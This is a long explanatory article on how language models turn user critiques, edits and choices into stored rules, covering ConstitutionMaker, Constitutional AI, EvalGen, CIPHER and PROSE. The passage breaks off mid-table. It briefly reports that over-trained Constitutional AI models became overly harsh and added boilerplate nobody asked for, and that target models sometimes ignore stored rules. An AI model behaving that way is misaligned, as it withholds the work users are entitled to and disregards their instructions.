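# How faithfully language models turn user feedback into rules for other models

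## What does it mean for a rule to be faithful to a user's feedback?

People who use language models constantly correct them, by calling an answer wrong or too formal, or by rewriting a paragraph themselves. A correction typed into a chat normally lasts only as long as the chat, so some products have a model turn it into a written instruction that a model receives in later conversations. The AI company Anthropic describes one such system in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude saves notes on the corrections users give and the approaches they confirm, and an index of those notes loads at the start of every later conversation.

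A user sees an output and gives feedback, which can be a critique, praise, an edit, or a choice between two answers. A writer model turns the feedback into a rule, a natural-language instruction that should hold beyond the case that prompted it. Many researchers call a rule a "principle" and a list of rules that work together a "constitution". The rule steers a target model, which may be the writer model itself in a later session, and the user then sees the target model's behaviour. Fidelity is how closely that behaviour matches what the user wanted, both in the cases the user meant and outside them. A rule's scope is the set of situations in which it should apply.

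The simplest way to give the target model a rule is to put it in the context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as the text a model can look back on while it generates new text. The rule can go in an ordinary message or in the system prompt, a block of text before the conversation where developers usually put standing instructions. Another way is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further. This changes the model's internal parameters, so the new behaviour no longer depends on any text in the context window.

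Much of the research also relies on pairwise preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a pairwise preference as a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response. The labels may come from people or from a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs, often by following written criteria. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment, where the judge scores one response on its own, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. A rule can be aimed at a judge model ("prefer the shorter answer"), and researchers also use judge models to measure whether another model obeyed a rule.

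### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a manager asks an assistant to summarise a meeting, gets two pages back, and replies, "This is too long." She means that the summary retells the whole discussion when she only needs the decisions, but she doesn't say so. A writer model that sees this exchange could reasonably produce any of the four rules below.

| Rule | Next meeting summary | Question about whether a landlord may keep a deposit | Bedtime story for her son |
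|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep every answer under 100 words." | Short, but drops decisions after a busy meeting | Loses the exceptions and deadlines that matter | Ends after one paragraph |
| "Keep meeting summaries under 100 words." | Short, but drops decisions after a busy meeting | No change | No change |
| "In meeting summaries, list decisions and action items and leave out the discussion." | As long as the list of decisions requires | No change | No change |
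| "The user prefers concise writing." | Somewhat shorter; the target model picks the amount | Possibly shorter, possibly without the caveats | Possibly shorter |

The rule about decisions and action items is the faithful one. The 100-word limit on meeting summaries would satisfy her on most days, but not after a meeting with fifteen decisions. But her four words don't show which rule she meant. A different manager, who reads everything on a phone between appointments, could have typed the same complaint and meant the broadest rule in the table. A researcher therefore can't measure fidelity just by comparing the rule with the feedback. The researcher also needs separate evidence of what the user wanted, for instance from asking her, testing the rule against other choices of hers that were held back, or simulating a user whose wishes are known in advance.

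An experiment that only checks whether the next summary is shorter would score both 100-word rules the same, though one of them ruins the bedtime story. Biases in judge models can also distort the results. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), earlier studies found that pairwise judges are sensitive to the order of the answers, favour their own generations, and reward length unless researchers control for it. A judge that rewards length may well mark down the short summary the manager asked for.

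Her complaint can go astray in at least five ways.

- The writer model can get the reason wrong. It treats "too long" as a complaint about word count, when she objected to the retold discussion.
- It can get the reason right and the scope wrong. "Give conclusions and leave out the discussion" suits her meetings, but on the deposit question she needs the reasoning. Applying a rule outside the scope the user intended is overgeneralization. The opposite error also happens, as when the rule covers only the Tuesday budget meeting.
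- A good rule can lose its content in later rewriting. Agents turn past conversations into lasting memory entries in a step called consolidation, and they also have to keep those entries short. When the memory index in Claude Code comes near its limit of 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, the software prompts Claude to shorten it and to merge or drop stale entries. The rule about decisions and action items could come out of such a merger as "be concise".
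- The target model can read the words differently from the model that wrote them. "Concise" might mean three sentences to one model and a page to another, and "action items" may or may not include a colleague's vague offer to look into something.
- The target model can simply disobey. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's instruction files carry no guarantee of strict compliance, least of all when instructions are vague or in conflict, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, make the general point that remembering a correction does not ensure that an agent acts on it.

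Most of these failures look the same to the manager, who sees only that next week's summary is wrong again. One failure can also mask another. If the target model follows an overbroad rule only half the time, her bedtime stories are affected less than she would expect from the rule's wording. Telling the failures apart usually requires reading the rule, which is possible only if the system has written one down.

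### Why write a rule down

Persistence is the most obvious reason. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), in *ConstitutionMaker*, observed that a critique typed into a chatbot often changes its next responses, but users have to repeat it in every new interaction. A stored rule saves them from repeating it and gives them something to check. In Claude Code the notes are plain text files, which the user can open, edit or delete.

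The argument for inspection is older than these products, and its best-known statement comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a project at Anthropic. The standard way to train an assistant at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People label tens of thousands of pairwise preferences, a second model learns to predict the labels, and the assistant then trains to score well with that second model. Bai and colleagues objected that even when developers publish the labels, nobody can take in their combined effect. They replaced the human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles, which they chose, by their own account, in an ad hoc way. (Helpfulness still relied on human labels.)

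In the first stage of their method, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour, criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote the answer. The researchers repeated this several times per prompt and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful of each pair, again using a randomly drawn principle. The researchers used these 182,831 choices to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

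Constitutional AI begins with the rule, so it doesn't test whether a writer model understands a user, but it does show how behaviour can drift from a rule that everyone can read. Models trained too much became overly harsh towards harmful prompts, or added boilerplate to most of their replies, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", although no principle required this. Bai and colleagues then rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. Their evidence for the improvement is qualitative, but it illustrates the practical appeal of a written rule, which people can edit when something goes wrong.

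### Training on the correction instead

Any feedback that the writer model leaves out of a rule is also lost to the model that follows it. An alternative is to train that second model directly on the corrected output.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used written feedback to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Annotators read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming in their own words. A model then wrote five refinements based on that comment, a model picked the one that seemed to incorporate the comment best, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements. The fine-tuned model is given no feedback, but it should ideally produce the kind of summary that people previously had to ask for.

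Feedback gets lost on this route too. Crowd workers checked how often a refinement dealt with the main point of the comment:

| Summary | Dealt with the main point |
|---|---|
| Refinement written without seeing the feedback | 30.8% |
| Refinement written with the feedback, picked at random | 49.6% |
| Refinement written with the feedback, best of five | 57.4% |
| Summary written from scratch by a person | 74.0% |

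The feedback helped a good deal, but even among the selected refinements, more than 40% missed the one thing the annotator had asked for. The models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and current ones would very likely do better. The people who wrote the feedback also wrote the human summaries from scratch, yet workers found that these addressed the main point in only about three cases out of four, which suggests that part of the shortfall lies in the measurement. After the model was trained on 5,000 examples, evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for a model trained directly on human summaries. Each figure has an error of 1.7 points, so the gap is too small to rely on. These numbers also don't measure how well the model followed any one person's wishes, because the training pooled comments from many annotators.

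Later methods use self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers, receives feedback and writes a better answer. Training then teaches it to give the better answer directly from the original prompt. What the model learns depends on the information given to the teacher. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that giving the teacher a critique matched step by step to the model's own reasoning outperformed giving it a correct solution by 5.27 points.

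Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take the feedback from ordinary conversation. After the user replies, the same model goes over its earlier answer a second time with the reply included in the prompt. For each token *y* of the answer, the method computes

log *p*(*y* | conversation, user's reply) − log *p*(*y* | conversation),

where both probabilities also take account of the answer up to that token. A negative value means that the token looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative values. When the user changed the subject, the values stayed close to zero.

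The results challenge the case for written rules. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained model beat its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. It matched, and at times exceeded, a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that a model can learn preferences from interaction that are hard to put into a prompt. The results call for some caution because one small model, Qwen3-8B, both played the user and judged the outcome, and because the comparisons covered only summaries, not the user's other requests.

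If a system trained on the manager's complaint "this is too long", the passages that retold the discussion would probably become less likely in her next summary. Whether her bedtime stories also got shorter would depend on how the training generalised, and she would have no written rule to check. She could undo the change only by giving the opposite feedback. This can work, since the model soon adapted when researchers reversed a simulated user's preference after 250 interactions, but deleting a line from a file is quicker. A person can also read the file and spot an instruction that shouldn't be there, whereas the training method, as its designers acknowledge, cannot by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

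### From written constitutions to stored corrections

Researchers wrote the rules for Constitutional AI in 2022, and later work has had models write the rules instead. In 2023 Petridis and colleagues built a tool that turned a user's praise, critiques and rewrites into principles for a chatbot's prompt. Around the same time, other researchers were developing prompt optimizers, which use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to errors or comments. In 2024 Findeis and colleagues had a model infer principles from people's pairwise choices instead of verbal feedback, a compression they call lossy and non-unique. Later work developed agents that keep memories between sessions. Mem0, a general memory system, dates from 2025, and in 2026 Zhou and colleagues stored users' corrections as rules with an explicit scope, which later feedback can revise.

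In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons, arguing that specific rules can work badly in situations their writers did not anticipate. It kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims for a model that understands its situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". Unlike Anthropic, the manager who types "this is too long" has given no reasons, so a writer model has to guess the reason if it attaches one to her rule.

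## What happens to a critique when a model rewrites it as a rule?

A writer model that has to guess a user's reason can show her its guesses and let her choose. ConstitutionMaker, a 2023 tool for customising chatbots, works this way. Petridis and colleagues designed it after watching eight professionals at a large technology company write principles by hand. The professionals struggled to work out what bothered them about a reply, which was often just an intuition, and then to phrase it as an instruction. They also found that rules generally worked better when the wording covered both what the chatbot should do and when.

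### How ConstitutionMaker writes a rule

The user names a chatbot, describes its purpose and starts talking to it. At each turn, the tool builds a prompt from that description, the conversation and the principles collected so far, then shows three candidate replies. The user can react to any of them in three ways.

- **Praise.** A model generates three reasons why the reply might be good, and the user picks one or types her own.
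- **Critique.** This works the same way, with reasons why the reply might be bad.
- **Rewrite.** The user edits the reply. A model first describes how the two versions differ and then derives a principle from that description. Petridis and colleagues added the intermediate step because it led to principles that captured the difference better.

After a user gives praise or a critique, the tool turns the user's reason into a rule, using a few-shot prompt (one that includes a few worked examples). It draws on the conversation to make the rule specific and conditional. The rule then goes into the chatbot's prompt. The user can edit it, or rewind the conversation to see whether the chatbot now behaves differently.

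A model adds content when it rewrites a critique as a rule. In one of Petridis and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a music chatbot "did not ask questions about the user's preferences". The model turns this into a principle that the chatbot should ask which genres or artists the user currently listens to before it recommends any music. The critique doesn't mention genres or artists. These additions are sensible and give the chatbot something definite to do, but they are guesses, because a user who wanted the chatbot to ask about her mood could have written the same critique.

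### What the user study measured

Petridis and colleagues tested ConstitutionMaker with 14 professionals who had all written prompts before. Each person spent 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes with a stripped-down version that showed one reply at a time and had them write principles by hand. One chatbot planned vacations and the other planned meals, and the researchers balanced the order of the tools and which chatbot each was paired with. Participants then rated both tools on a seven-point scale.

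| Statement | ConstitutionMaker | Writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| My rules can effectively guide the bot | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| It was easy to turn my feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| I had to work very hard mentally (lower is better) | 3.00 | 5.21 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but a fifth rating, of how diverse the rules were, did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker, and they wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with it, compared with 4.42 without it.

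These results measure what users thought. Participants who rewound a conversation felt that the chatbot followed the ConstitutionMaker principles better, but nobody tested whether its behaviour in new conversations matched what they wanted. A well-phrased rule could be rated highly and still misstate the user's intent. The number of principles doesn't show whether they captured that intent either, since the researchers had encouraged everyone to write at least ten per chatbot and ConstitutionMaker made that easier.

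The study also can't separate the effect of the generated reasons from the effect of seeing three replies, because the stripped-down version had neither. The extra replies probably mattered. One participant told the vacation chatbot that she was travelling with two young children and later asked for hikes. Only one of the three replies mentioned that its hikes suited young children. She praised that reply, and said afterwards that with a single reply she sometimes didn't know what she was missing.

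### Rules that are too narrow, too vague or in conflict

The model turned her praise into the principle "Consider information previously inputted by the user when providing recommendations." This is much broader than a preference for child-friendly hikes, though she may well have wanted the broader version.

In another session the tool made the opposite mistake and wrote a rule that was too specific. A participant asked for help narrowing down vacation options, and the chatbot began asking him questions, although no principle required it. He liked this and chose a suggested reason that praised the chatbot for asking about his budget. The tool wrote, "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." From then on the chatbot asked only about the budget before making a recommendation. The rule worsened the behaviour he had praised, because it kept one example of gathering context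 and lost the general habit. Petridis and colleagues report that overspecified rules like this one were rare.

People who wrote rules by hand more often had the opposite problem. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" for the meal chatbot, but he meant that it should ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan. Underspecified rules like this often had no effect on the replies, which frustrated their writers.

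Rules could also conflict. A participant looking for dog-friendly hotels got three suggestions and wrote a rule requiring at least ten. Later he asked the chatbot which option on a list it recommended. It listed the good points of every option, so he wrote another rule requiring exactly one recommendation. The chatbot then alternated between following the first rule and the second. Both complaints were reasonable, since he wanted a long list while browsing and a single answer when deciding, but neither rule included the situation it came from.

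He wrote both of these rules by hand, so people can lose the scope of a complaint just as writer models can. Petridis and colleagues attribute the problem to giving feedback on one turn at a time, and they suggest that a model could compare principles in pairs and flag contradictions. That check would have caught this contradiction, but to fix it the model would need the distinction between browsing and deciding, which was in the conversation but not in the rules. Another participant proposed finishing a whole conversation before writing any principles, which would at least have put both hotel requests in view at once.

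### When the model supplies the reason

One participant asked the meal chatbot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one. He disliked the answer but couldn't explain why, so he picked a suggested reason from the critique menu, which was that the reply gave no information about the other pizzerias. The tool turned this into a principle that when a user asks about an attribute of items in any list, the chatbot should cover every item that has it. The new replies compared all the crusts. He said later that the suggestions had given him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike.

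He might equally have disliked the reply because it gave no evidence for its choice, and that reason would have led to a very different rule. Petridis and colleagues recorded where each of the 95 ConstitutionMaker principles came from, which indicates how often users relied on the model's reasons.

| Source of the principle | Reason suggested by the model | Reason written by the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
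| Praise | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Critique | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Rewritten reply | – | – | 13 |
| Typed directly by the user | – | – | 14 |

Nearly half of the principles (45 of 95) started from a reason that a model had written. People usually typed their own reason when they disliked a reply, but almost always picked one of the model's suggestions when they liked it. This could be because a mistake is easier to point to than what makes a reply good. People may also have been lazy when giving praise, since picking a suggestion is quicker than typing and less is at stake.

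A suggested reason helps when the user already has a view and can check the suggestion against it. One participant told the vacation chatbot about a week-long trip to Japan and immediately got a seven-day itinerary. She wrote that the reply ignored the user's interests, and the tool turned her critique into a rule to ask about interests before providing an itinerary. She said the rule expressed what she meant better than she could. She could compare the rule with her own reason, whereas the participant with the pizzerias had only his dislike of the reply, which many reasons could have explained.

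Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably tell the real reasons for their choices from plausible ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on the kind of judgement people make when they label data for language models. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the reply they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for its specific and accurate information.

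The 9% figure doesn't carry over to ConstitutionMaker, because this experiment involved deception and ConstitutionMaker shows users the reply they actually reacted to. Some of Wu's participants gave justifications that matched their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap, which suggests that they retained some of their first view. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a user's agreement with a suggested reason as strong evidence that the reason was hers.

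The participant's other choices would be better evidence. Someone who really objected to the missing pizzerias should also prefer a full comparison when asking about hotels. A tool could also ask for the user's own words before showing any suggestions. ConstitutionMaker did neither, and its praise-based principles most need such a check because so many of their reasons were borrowed.

Even when users explain a complaint in their own words, they may leave out some of what bothers them. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares website critiques from several sources. The critiques people wrote themselves focused on filters and the shopping cart, while those inferred from how people used the sites focused on search. People also produced fewer critiques than any other source. People who struggle with a search box may not think to mention it.

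### Is there a fixed intent to preserve?

A user may not have wanted anything definite until she saw the output, or what she wants may change as she sees more outputs. This is an objection to judging a rule by whether it preserves what she wanted.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes. The default task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

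Participants' standards changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them find out what their criteria are. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but EvalGen made them finish the round and start a new one to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," became unsure about hashtags after noticing that some outputs contained tags like "#Nike" and others just the name.

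The hashtag example also shows that people can mean different things by the same criterion. All the participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags. One of them meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't extract Nike at all. Another wanted Nike in the output, just without the symbol. GPT-4 gave both of them the same check, code that looked for the "#" character. The check worked for the person who wanted the name but not for the one who wanted it left out. No amount of grading helped, because all the candidate checks for that criterion were based on the same misreading.

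It is unclear how serious criteria drift is for a system that stores rules. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have settled their participants' criteria, since the criteria adapted to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts, which keep refining the law as new cases arrive. This is an argument by analogy, and 40-minute sessions can't confirm it. Most participants were also grading someone else's task, and a manager who reads summaries of her own meetings every week probably has firmer views. Designers still take the problem seriously, however. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a text-scoring tool that uses language models and derives its criteria from examples, because users discover what they want by looking at outputs.

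The two kinds of change also affect fidelity differently. The people who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns had a clear standard and gave it up, perhaps because they had seen what the model could manage. A rule written from their first grades would have been faithful at the time but later out of date. In the hashtag case, there may have been no earlier view for a rule to capture. A writer model that picks one reading without telling the user is making the decision for them.

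A study of scientists suggests that some parts of a judgement are more stable than others. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, but participants weren't told this. Their overall ratings of it agreed only moderately between rounds, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the study found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and six other criteria.

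If this holds for everyday feedback, a rule about which qualities matter, such as "leave out the discussion", should last longer than one that fixes a threshold, such as "under 100 words". The evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights for the whole group, and a single scientist's priorities could have shifted without showing up. They also tuned a judge model to the first round of ratings and used it to pick new ideas for the second. Scores for the AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29 points out of 10, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44, so there was no sign of improvement. Both changes are small, and the rise for the unchanged idea could be chance. Still, the example shows how a system that tests a new rule only by asking whether the user is happier now can credit the rule with a rise that would have happened anyway.

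### Asking the user

An obvious remedy for many of these problems is to ask the user what they meant. Asking the manager whether she wanted fewer words or only the decisions would have ruled out most of the rules that fitted her complaint. Petridis and colleagues suggested that if a user writes a vague principle about asking follow-up questions, a model could ask what kind of questions they have in mind and update the principle with their answer.

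In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested how much asking people questions helps a model learn their preferences. They studied 388 people on three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. In some groups, GPT-4 interviewed each person for five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases. In others, people had up to five minutes to write a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. The researchers gave GPT-4 the interview or the paragraph and measured how much probability it assigned to the person's actual answers.

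Interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the samples were too small to be sure of the result for bread. People found interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

On email addresses, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions when given a person's own paragraph describing their preferences than when given nothing. Some of that may be noise, but some people had also described preferences they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overestimated how well their paragraphs covered their preferences. On the articles, they rated the coverage 5.3 out of 7, then lowered it to 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

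Questions could also plant ideas, just as suggested reasons can. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the test answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. But the comparison was between groups, so it would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

In Li and colleagues' method, GPT-4 reads the whole interview each time it makes a prediction and never writes a rule. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) adds a rule-writing step with CLIPR, a system for assistants and household robots that choose from a list of possible actions. Starting from a handful of sample requests, a model looks for attributes that distinguish the available options and that the conversation hasn't settled, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It asks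 about them and compiles the answers into a numbered list of rules.

Once CLIPR is in use, the user accepts each decision or names the one she would have preferred. The system considers asking another question when

μ − *a* > 1.5σ,

where *a* is its accuracy on the latest batch of decisions, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy so far. It also does this at the very start, when it has too little history to compare. If the answer leads to a revised set of rules, CLIPR adopts the revision only if it does at least as well as the old rules on decisions that the user has already judged.

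The table compares the accuracy of CLIPR's rules with that of a model that reads the raw interview, as in Li and colleagues' method.

| Test | Rules (CLIPR) | Raw interview | No information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, simulated user | 83.3% | 64.0% | 50.3% |
| Tidying a house, simulated user | 47.8% | 33.8% | 28.0% |
| Fetching objects, simulated user | 67.1% | 60.3% | 30.8% |
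| 30 people, familiar kinds of kitchen task | 84.0% | 69.5% | – |
| 30 people, new kinds of task | 87.3% | 85.3% | – |

Hyk and Saisubramanian take this as a sign that compiling answers into explicit rules is valuable. The comparison doesn't isolate that step, though, because CLIPR could ask further questions when its accuracy dropped and the interview method could not. When they ran the 30-person test with a simulated user instead, the raw interview scored 100% on the familiar tasks and CLIPR's rules scored 94.6%. On the new tasks, the rules were ahead by about one point. These results suggest that rules written from good answers can work about as well as the answers themselves, but they don't show that writing the rules improves performance. The rules are also shorter and easier to check than the answers.

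Of the 30 participants, 96.7% agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. But small changes of meaning are easy to overlook. In an excerpt from the user study, a person asks the assistant to avoid caffeine "after 2 pm", and the rule forbids caffeinated drinks "after lunch". If they eat at noon, the rule rules out a coffee at one o'clock, which their request allowed. The same person explains that they are on a diet but like sweet things, so they prefer fruit to chips. The corresponding rule is only to favour healthier snacks over indulgent ones, which leaves out their liking for sweet things.

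CLIPR tests revisions against earlier decisions, which offers some protection against bad ones. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers to the follow-up questions, the system accepted only 8 of the 33 resulting revisions. The check improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. A similar check might have stopped the budget rule in ConstitutionMaker if the participant had already approved replies in which the chatbot asked about other things.

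CLIPR depends on a verdict for every decision, which few people would give to an ordinary chatbot. It also assumes that preferences stay the same, as Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge. When a user changes her mind, her earlier verdicts count against the revision she now wants, and the system may reject it. Several people who tried EvalGen realised that they needed to change their earlier grades, and were glad that the tool allowed it. CLIPR's users would need to be able to change their verdicts too.

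## Can a model infer a user's rules from their edits and writing?

People often fix a model's draft before they use it. These edits take no extra effort, unlike the verdicts that CLIPR needs on every decision, and they show what people do, which can differ from what they say. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices between situations in which a model might offer to draft something. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no effect on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. A system based on their behaviour predicted 61.3% of the choices, slightly more than the 57.7% predicted by one designed around their stated preferences. Edits also come without reasons, so a writer model has to infer them.

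### Learning from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov et al., 2024) introduced PRELUDE, the standard test of whether a model can infer a user's rules from their edits. In each round, a user supplies a document to summarise or notes to turn into an email. The agent writes a draft *y*, and the user edits it into *y*′. The agent is scored by the edit distance Δ(*y*, *y*′), the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn *y* into *y*′. Its goal is to minimise the total edit distance over 200 rounds.

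All the user's edits follow a hidden preference that depends on where the document came from. The user wants brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and a playful story for young children when the document is a news article. The agent never sees the source, so it has to infer when each preference applies as well as what it is.

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, CIPHER, handles each round as follows.

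1. It finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one (either one or five of them) and retrieves the preferences it inferred for them.
2. If it has retrieved several, a model combines them into one description.
3. The agent writes a draft that follows the description, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise it asks a model which preference would best explain the edits, and stores the answer with a representation of the document.

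GPT-4 wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences, and simulated the user. As the user, it first checked whether a draft satisfied the hidden preference, and edited the draft only if it didn't. Without this check, it edited every draft, including those that needed no changes.

| Method | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, inferred from the early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
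| Five similar past edits in the prompt, no description | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. A version that measured similarity between documents differently cut it by 73% for emails. Using a single description for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning at all, possibly because a style that suits one kind of document fits the user's preferences for other kinds worse than the model's default does.

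CIPHER also partly confused which preferences applied to which kinds of document. The user's hidden preference for paper abstracts was tweet-like text with emojis, but in round 193 CIPHER's description of it still included bullet points, which the user wanted only for Wikipedia pages.

Gao and colleagues also had three people edit drafts. The three editors left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written from the true preference. But they were following preferences the researchers had assigned, so the test doesn't show whether CIPHER can discover a person's own preferences.

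### Learning from whole texts

*PREDICT* (2024) and *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), both by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, criticise several parts of this test. Its preferences overlap, with "short", "brief" or "concise" appearing in four of the five sets for summaries, so an agent that confuses two sources can still be partly right. Some preferences, such as "clear", describe what a model does anyway. The user's yes-or-no decision about editing is also crude, because a draft that meets only 65% of the preferences may pass without penalty.

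Edit distance is also a poor measure of style. GPT-4o wrote two haikus about hot dogs from the same prompt, and one of them was closer to a plain sentence written to a different instruction (16 tokens) than to the other haiku (17 tokens).

The most serious problem for fidelity is that the draft influences the edit. In another example, an agent wrongly summarises the hot dog article as a list of questions and answers. The simulated user, who wants a style for young children, simplifies the words but keeps the questions. When the same user writes a summary from scratch, it contains no questions. An agent that learned from the edited version could easily conclude that the user likes questions.

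Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore built a new test, PLUME, in which GPT-4o still plays the user but writes its own version of every text. Each set of preferences contains four that a model would be unlikely to follow by default, such as rhyme, modern slang, semicolons and a screenplay format. A judge model scores the agent's text on each hidden preference from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to 2 (clearly exhibits it).

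Their method, PREDICT, first writes a text from its current description and compares that text with the user's. A model revises the description to account for the differences, and the agent writes again, up to three times. PREDICT also splits the description into parts, so that "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" becomes one preference for conditional expressions and another for emojis. A model then checks each part against several of the user's texts and drops any part with too little support. The 2025 version, PROSE, works much the same way.

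The researchers report gains on a scale where 0% is the score without any preferences and 100% is the score with the true preferences. PREDICT beat CIPHER by 41 points on PLUME. PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points, averaged over four models. When a method equivalent to CIPHER used PROSE's improved prompts, the lead fell to 12 points, so nearly two thirds of PROSE's gain came from better prompts.

The check against several texts added less than two points. It did remove some bad rules, such as "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one passage. But it also removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly", because the user asked them often. The true preference was to include rhetorical questions, so the agent lost a rule that was wrong only in the word "sparingly".

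A simpler alternative is to put the user's earlier texts in the prompt without describing them. On average this scored 1.37 on the judge's scale, against 1.07 for PROSE, although the two were nearly equal with GPT-4o. The texts worked better for preferences about form, such as writing in the style of a tweet, and descriptions worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical. Using both gave the best result, 1.49. For most of the models tested, then, the description left out something useful that was in the texts. But it takes up only about a tenth of the space in the prompt, and a user can read and correct it.

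### Good drafts from wrong descriptions

Because the researchers write the hidden preferences themselves, they can compare an inferred preference with the true one. PRELUDE does this with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. An inferred preference counts as correct if it is closer to the true preference than to the preference for any other source. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails. The versions of CIPHER scored 48–57% for summaries and 36–49% for emails. The version that needed the least email editing had the lowest accuracy, though results varied a lot between runs.

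This measure doesn't distinguish a partly correct description from a complete one, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a judge model rate how similar the inferred preferences in PLUME were to the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 4. PROSE's descriptions averaged 1.49, between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar". Yet its texts scored about 73% of the way from writing with no preferences to writing with the true ones.

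A description can produce good text even if it lists the effects of a preference rather than the preference itself. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that "use hashtags for emphasis" and "write in the style of a tweet" can lead to much the same summary. The two would probably give different results for a long report. A description can also contain errors that do no harm in the test, because they match the model's default behavior or don't apply to the test task, but that could matter in a later task.

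Suppose the manager from the earlier example edits two sentences in her meeting summaries. Both of the rules below explain her edits exactly.

| Sentence in the draft | "Leave out the discussion" | "Leave out what individual people said or did" |
|---|---|---|
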